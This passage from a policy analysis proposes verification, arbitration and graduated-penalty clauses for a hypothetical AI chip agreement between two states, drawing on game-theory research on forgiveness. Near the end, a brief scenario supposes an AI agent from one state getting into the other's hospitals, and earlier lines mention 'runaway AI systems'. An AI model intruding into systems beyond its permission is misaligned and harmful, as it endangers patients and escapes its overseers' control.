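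A full snapback would also be far too large a penalty here. It would stop all sales to B over 4% of one shipment, and B might then expel the inspectors who were watching the other 9,600 chips. The Iran deal softened its snapback by protecting existing contracts from retroactive sanctions, as long as the work under them complied with the deal and UN resolutions. A and B could limit the penalty further by restoring restrictions only on the company involved.

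### Arbitration or party control

In arbitration, two states let an independent person or panel decide their dispute and promise to accept the result. This would remove an odd feature of Phase One, which lets the accused government assess the complaint and the complaining government choose the penalty. A neutral finding can also make concessions easier, since B's leader could blame the arbitrators for a concession that might look weak if A had demanded it.

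The United States and China have some experience of this. In a 2019 dispute over American anti-dumping duties, WTO arbitrators allowed China to retaliate against about $3.6 billion of trade a year, roughly half the $7 billion or so it had requested. The decision limited China's lawful retaliation but did not end the dispute.

Both governments have also rejected rulings on matters they considered vital. The United States did not accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and dismissed the tribunal's 2016 award as void. A general promise to arbitrate disputes over chips would probably fail the same way once one side called the subject a matter of national security.

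Party control works better with secret evidence and requires each government's consent at every step, so neither is likely to withdraw over a single surprise ruling. Its drawback is deadlock, unless one side has the power to act alone. The stronger side may not mind this drawback much. In 1987, for example, Japan accepted American tariffs partly because it had few good alternatives.

Voting by a group of states is a compromise between the two, though the effect of a seemingly neutral voting rule can depend heavily on which states take part. Under the Iran deal, five of the eight participants could decide a dispute over inspectors' access to a site, even if Iran objected. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left, the remaining Western members had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China to join them.

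Arbitration would probably serve A and B best on a narrow question of fact. They could ask a panel of three only how many of the listed chips are at the declared site, and decide for themselves whether A's export rules are legitimate and what penalty follows. Engineers could answer the panel's question within 15 days by checking serial numbers. B would risk less than in a full trial, and A would get a finding that other governments could trust.

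The two states would have to agree on how to choose the third panel member before any dispute arose. They could agree on a list of ten engineers from other countries, replace anyone who died or lost either side's confidence, and draw one name by lot when a case began. Otherwise B could delay the count by rejecting every candidate A proposed.

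## Responding to a breach without a spiral of retaliation

A panel of engineers could tell State A how many of its chips are at the declared site, but A must still choose a response, possibly before anyone has counted them. If A punishes a diversion that never happened, it gives State B a genuine grievance, but if it ignores a real diversion, the next one may be larger. Game theorists study this choice with a simple model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

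### How one false accusation starts a feud

Suppose country A sells chips to country B, which sells rare minerals to A. In each round, each government either supplies the other or withholds. Each earns 3 points if both supply and 1 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In any single round, a government does better by withholding, whatever the other does, but if both withhold, each earns 1 instead of 3. Repeated rounds give them a reason to supply, because each can respond to the other's choice in the next round.

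Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play this game against each other. Tit for tat won both of his tournaments. It supplies in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two governments that follow it earn 3 points a round until one of them makes a mistake. Here, A's analysts wrongly report after round 1 that B has withheld:

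| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies | Supplies | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Withholds | Supplies | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Supplies | Withholds | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Withholds | Supplies | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Supplies | Withholds | 0 | 5 |

From round 2 each government averages 2.5 points. The feud continues indefinitely, although neither side ever set out to cheat.

Further errors make things worse, because an error during the feud can leave both governments withholding at once. If a government is as likely to imagine a breach as to miss a real one, the two eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, for an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat does badly however low the error rate is. Rare errors take longer to start a feud, but the feud then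 lasts until another error happens to end it.

The mix of errors matters a great deal. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's*, give a formula for the average that, at these payoffs, becomes:

(3 + 5*r* + *r*²) ÷ (1 + *r*)²

Here *r* is the chance of imagining a breach divided by the chance of missing one. If *r* is 1, the average is 2.25. If *r* is 9, the average falls to 1.29, little better than permanent withholding. If *r* is 1/9, it rises to 2.89. Two governments that only copy each other would therefore do better to overlook some breaches than to punish imaginary ones. The calculation assumes that neither is looking for chances to cheat.

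### How much to forgive

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that a more forgiving rule does better when errors occur. Under this rule, A always supplies after B has supplied, and still supplies with probability *q* after B has withheld. A higher *q* ends feuds sooner, but if *q* is too high, B can profit from cheating.

Suppose B withholds once and then supplies again. It earns 5 in the first round. In the next it earns 3 if A forgives and 0 if A retaliates, which averages 3*q*. By supplying in both rounds, B would have earned 6. Cheating once therefore gains B nothing as long as:

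5 + 3*q* ≤ 6, or *q* ≤ 1/3

If B withholds in every round, it averages 1 + 4*q*, which is no better than 3 when *q* is at most 1/2. The other kind of cheating sets a stricter limit of 1/3, so A can forgive one act of withholding in three without letting B gain from either kind. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit Molander with finding the rule first.

When both governments follow this rule, each retaliation has a two-thirds chance of provoking another. A feud then averages three acts of withholding, counting the first, and has about a 2% chance of going beyond ten.

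The figure of one-third depends on the set-up. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) reproduced Nowak and Sigmund's computer experiment, in which higher-scoring strategies spread through a population. Strategies that nearly always defected did well at first, until a close relative of tit for tat displaced them. More forgiving strategies then took over one after another, ending with one that forgave 30% of defections. But when Grim let players meet only their neighbours on a grid, the best strategy forgave about two-thirds. Neither number is a sound basis for deciding how many smuggling cases Washington should overlook.

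Forgiveness also requires that both states expect to keep dealing with each other for long enough. According to a theorem in Axelrod (2000), *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, tit for tat is a best reply to itself at these payoffs only if the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the current one. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the safe rate of forgiveness falls from one in three defections to about one in four. Washington and Beijing last extended their truce by only two months, which may be too short for either to risk forgiving a breach.

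Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They restored the original programs and reran the tournament with a 1% chance that any move would be reversed. Tit for tat dropped from 1st place to 28th, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, so generosity alone does not explain success against a mix of strategies. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

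### Accepting a penalty after a mistake

A government can also repair its own mistakes. Under a "contrite" version of tit for tat, a player that withholds by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. Suppose B's contractor sends 400 chips to the wrong address, and A holds back a shipment in response. B keeps supplying minerals, and both return to normal trade in the next round.

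*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even faster and did not expose the contrite player to exploitation.

However, contrition works only if both sides agree on who made the mistake. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found that two contrite players fall into the same cycle of retaliation if one wrongly believes that the other has cheated. If A's analysts have misread the evidence, B has nothing to regret and A thinks its penalty is fair. A joint count of the chips can settle who is right. If all 10,000 are present, A knows that its penalty was the mistake,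 so it can lift the penalty and accept B's retaliation without responding.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that both governments prefer mutual supply to mutual withholding, but some officials may not. If A fears B's army so much that mutual withholding is worth 4 points to it instead of 1, A will withhold no matter what B does, even if B forgives past breaches. Rules for responding to breaches can't make a government want to trade, but a government that wants no trade may still want to avoid an accidental conflict.

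The game also starts afresh each round, but a state that steals a model keeps it. If a single breach is worth 6 points or more instead of 5, the safe rate of forgiveness falls to zero, and even certain retaliation in the next round no longer leaves a one-time thief worse off. States should therefore reserve forgiveness for breaches involving things they can take back or do without, such as a late shipment, and rely on prevention to protect model weights and chip designs.

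The players in the model are equally strong, but a state that depends on the other's market or army may simply accept a penalty, as Japan did in 1987. Real governments also have several decision-makers. A president who overlooks a diversion may face an angry Congress, and a ministry may retaliate before the leader has decided whether to forgive. No politician could defend letting off one in three offenders at random, so governments need to build forgiveness into rules they can explain.

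### Five clauses for a measured response

International law already contains some of these rules. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the UN's International Law Commission dealt with countermeasures in the legal sense, meaning acts that would be unlawful if they did not answer another state's breach. They must be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible and end once the other state complies. The injured state must normally ask for compliance and offer to negotiate first. If it was wrong about the breach, it is responsible for its own unlawful act. But these articles do not restrict penalties that were lawful anyway, such as refusing a licence that A never promised. A and B could agree on the following, with figures chosen for illustration:

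1. A waits 21 days after a written complaint before it imposes a penalty. Meanwhile, it may hold back new chips from the company under suspicion.
2. The company loses at most twice the chip time that it diverted. If B thinks the penalty is wrong, B may answer with a measure worth at most two-thirds as much, and any further answer must shrink in the same proportion.
3. Penalties delay deliveries. They do not cancel contracts, seize property or damage equipment.
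4. Each penalty notice says what would end the penalty. A lifts it within ten days of an inspection that confirms this, once any delay due under clause 2 has run.
5. The emergency line for AI incidents stays open whatever else either side suspends.

Each of these clauses arguably weakens the deterrent against cheating. During the 21-day pause, for example, a military laboratory could run 400 diverted chips for about 200,000 chip-hours. But the pause gives A time to check an alarm that may well be false, and a guilty company's penalty also covers any use of the chips during those weeks.

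The limit on the size of a penalty has to allow for diversions that A never discovers. If A catches half of them, a one-for-one penalty takes away, on average, only half of the chip time a smuggler gains. With a double penalty the smuggler breaks even, and loses on average only if A catches more than half. The two-thirds limit on answers applies the generous rule to the size of each measure instead of its probability. Even if the two sides never agree, a penalty of 90 leads to answers of 60, 40 and so on, and the total cannot exceed 270. Phase One banned retaliation against a good-faith penalty altogether, which an angry government may find harder to obey than a limit. The weak point is measurement, because trade value would let A and B compare chips with gallium but is a poor guide to the military value of either.

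A delay hurts a buyer when newer chips appear every year, so a reversible penalty can be stronger than it looks. If the company turns out to be innocent, A can fully restore future deliveries. A could also require the company to deposit money before the sale. Axelrod, discussing research by Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie, explains that such a bond reduces the gain from cheating, limits the victim's loss and signals that whoever posts it intends to behave. A company backed by its government might not mind losing the deposit, so the bond would work better against smugglers than against B's army.

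Axelrod's tournaments provide the strongest evidence for giving violators a way back. One program cooperated until the other player first defected, then never cooperated again. It came 52nd of 62 entries in the second tournament, and last among the 39 that never defected first. Its punishment was the most severe possible, but it could not announce it in advance, and once it was provoked, the other player had no reason to cooperate. The American Entity List has a similar problem when a company cannot tell what would get it removed. A can still make companies serve the delay after they return the chips, so that they don't expect to commit a breach without a penalty.

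Keeping the emergency line open after a breach by State B does not reward B, because State A needs warnings about B's runaway AI systems as much as B needs warnings about A's. Cutting the line might express anger, but it would also hurt A. The calls that Beijing left unanswered suggest that a clause requiring the line to stay open may not be enough on its own.

### What escape clauses have achieved

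An escape clause lets a state lawfully suspend an obligation temporarily when keeping it becomes too difficult at home. Under WTO rules, for example, a country can temporarily restrict imports that seriously injure one of its industries. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sign trade agreements without knowing how much pressure they will face later. If the agreement has no exit, they may refuse to sign or may abandon it during a crisis. An escape clause makes agreements easier to reach and more durable, but only if a government has to give something up to use it, because otherwise governments would invoke it whenever an industry complained.

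Some evidence suggests that flexibility need not weaken an agreement. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008) that countries with working anti-dumping laws, another legal way to raise tariffs temporarily, were more likely to join the WTO and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. These countries may also differ from others in other ways, though Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for that.

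The lesson applies best to visible trade measures. If China faced a domestic shortage of yttrium, it could announce a 90-day suspension of its licensing promise and lower a tariff in return. The United States would see the suspension, know when it ends and be compensated for it. An escape clause for the promise to keep chips from an army would be much more dangerous, because B could train a weapons model during the 90 days and keep it afterwards. A and B should exclude that promise, and the right to inspect, from any escape clause.

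### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think fear would restrain rivals where agreements could not. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon face what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disable the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons because the other could destroy it in return.

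A clear advantage of this approach over the five clauses is that it could restrain a government with no interest in trade or agreements. It also needs no inspectors or treaty.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts part of the argument, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down while a race would speed them up. But it warns that states may learn to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles and "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". A state could also attack by mistake. It usually knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it would have to infer from outside what a rival's data centre was computing, and a wrong guess could lead it to attack another country over an ordinary commercial project.

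Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation, as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without wanting nuclear war. They point out that states already have the means and the motive to threaten each other's AI projects, and argue that careful management could prevent escalation. This is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but it does not show that deterrence would stay stable once projects were well protected. If the threat exists anyway, governments have more reason to agree on how to raise questions about a suspicious data centre before anyone attacks it.

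Sabotage would also be a poor response to smaller breaches, because B would hardly believe that A would risk a war over 4% of one chip shipment.

### If the chips come back

Suppose A and B have adopted the five clauses and a rule that inspectors may enter within five days of a written request.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A names the site and the approximate number of missing chips, and asks for a joint count. It holds back new chips from the company. B orders the company to keep its logs and camera recordings. |
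| 5 | Inspectors from both states check 74 serial numbers and cannot find three of the chips. A full count shows that 400 are missing. |
| 12 | The recordings show crates leaving 20 days before A's complaint. B traces them to a military laboratory and says that a manager lent out the chips without permission. |
| 20 | The chips return, and the inspectors read their identifiers. |
| 21 | The pause ends, and A announces a penalty. |

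The chips were away for 40 days, or 16,000 chip-days. The company can lose up to twice that, so A delays 800 chips from the company's next order by 40 days. B does not retaliate, and the company receives the chips on day 61.

A may never learn whether the manager acted alone, but it doesn't have to decide, because the penalty depends only on how many chips were missing and for how long. B can maintain its explanation, and A avoids accusing B's government of something it can't prove.

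The laboratory keeps whatever it made. At the speed assumed earlier for H200s, 400 chips could perform about 5.5 × 10²³ operations in 40 days, a little over half the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. A might therefore sell the company its next chips in smaller batches and count each batch before sending another.

### If B refuses access

B might instead reply on day 5 that the site is closed for security reasons. That refusal is itself a breach, though A still has no proof that any chips are missing. The main reason for generosity was doubt about the facts, which doesn't apply to the refusal. A should still observe the pause, because B's leaders may not have approved the refusal and could reverse it.

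If nothing has changed by day 21, A needs a way to calculate a penalty without counting the chips. A and B could have agreed that, when access is refused, the suspected chips are treated as missing since the last successful inspection. If that inspection was 30 days before the complaint, then by day 60 the 400 chips would be treated as missing for 90 days, and A could delay 800 chips for 90 days. The penalty grows for as long as B refuses access. If B later allows access and the recordings show that the chips never left, A cancels the whole penalty.

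B may respond by slowing its mineral licences. If B stays within the two-thirds limit, A can choose not to retaliate, and both can keep trading in everything else. If B stops all mineral exports, it has rejected the procedure, and A may have to choose between a wider trade conflict and accepting the loss. The clauses make that choice less likely but do not rule it out.

Suppose on day 70 an AI agent from A gets into another of B's hospitals. A must still send its warning within the hour, and B must still acknowledge it. The argument over the 400 chips could last months longer. A would have to plan as though the laboratory has the chips, while continuing to sell to companies in B that let inspectors in. On any day, B could stop the penalty from growing by admitting the inspectors and handing over the recordings.
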